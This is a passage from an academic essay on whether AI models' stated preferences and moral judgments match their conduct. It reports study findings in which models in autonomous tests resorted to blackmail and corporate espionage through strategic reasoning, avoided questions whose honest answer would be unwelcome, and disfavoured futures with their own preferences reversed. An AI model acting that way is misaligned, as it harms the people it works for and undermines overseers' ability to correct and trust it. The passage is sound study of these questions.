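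Some evidence connects the rankings more closely with behaviour. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The models only stated these choices, but Wang and colleagues observed models carrying out theirs. Those models more often chose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also strongly favoured questions that invited the kind of writing they produced when free to write anything.

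Wang and colleagues use "preference" only to mean a disposition to choose. A model might have such a disposition because the chosen thing is a final end, because it is a means to something else, or because training produced a habit that serves no end. We cannot tell which from the choices alone. The choices also concern kayaks, poverty, tedious work and much else, with no sign of a single end that explains them all, so they are poor evidence about how a paperclip maximizer would behave.

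One result does resemble Häggström's maximizer, which judges a new goal by its old one. In *Utility Engineering*, larger models assigned lower utility to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed, but the researchers say this does not show that the models actively resist such changes.

### Moral judgment and conduct

Training a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly in many other situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but uneven. They found that narrow training shifted a model's internal activity in similar ways on the training prompts and the evaluation prompts.

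This suggests that a model's conduct in one area is connected with its conduct in others. Railton suggests that engineers could not easily remove moral sensitivity without damaging general intelligence, so the effect would support his hypothesis only if the models also became worse at reasoning. If their reasoning stayed intact, the effect would count against it.

Capable reasoning can accompany bad conduct. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces text from *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic's report on tests in which models had considerable autonomy and faced obstacles to their goals. According to that text, models from every major provider tested were sometimes willing to do harmful things such as blackmail and corporate espionage, and they did so because of strategic reasoning, not confusion. A model that judged blackmail wrong and did it anyway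 would resemble an akratic agent. A defender of the unity argument could more easily accept a model that judged the blackmail justified, because its moral judgment would be poor too.

Other work suggests that models can act against the values they express. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues, which found that different models express nearly the same values but often act quite differently from what they say. In Wang and colleagues' own experiment, models strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, an aversion that a helpful and honest model should not have. But a model may endorse honesty only because it has learned what people say about honesty. In that case, a strong internalist would deny that the model had made a moral judgment.

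Zhou and Ackerman found one case in which models' conduct fit ordinary moral judgment. When winning would fund a harmful cause, the models' work won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. However, the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the models may have been following that training.

The same problem affects comparisons between more and less capable models. Mazeika and colleagues found that the more capable a model was, the more it disfavoured outcomes in which an AI gains coercive power. The unity argument predicts this, but developers who make models more capable usually also train them to behave well. A more direct test would be to improve a model's reasoning without rewarding good conduct, then check whether its conduct improved.
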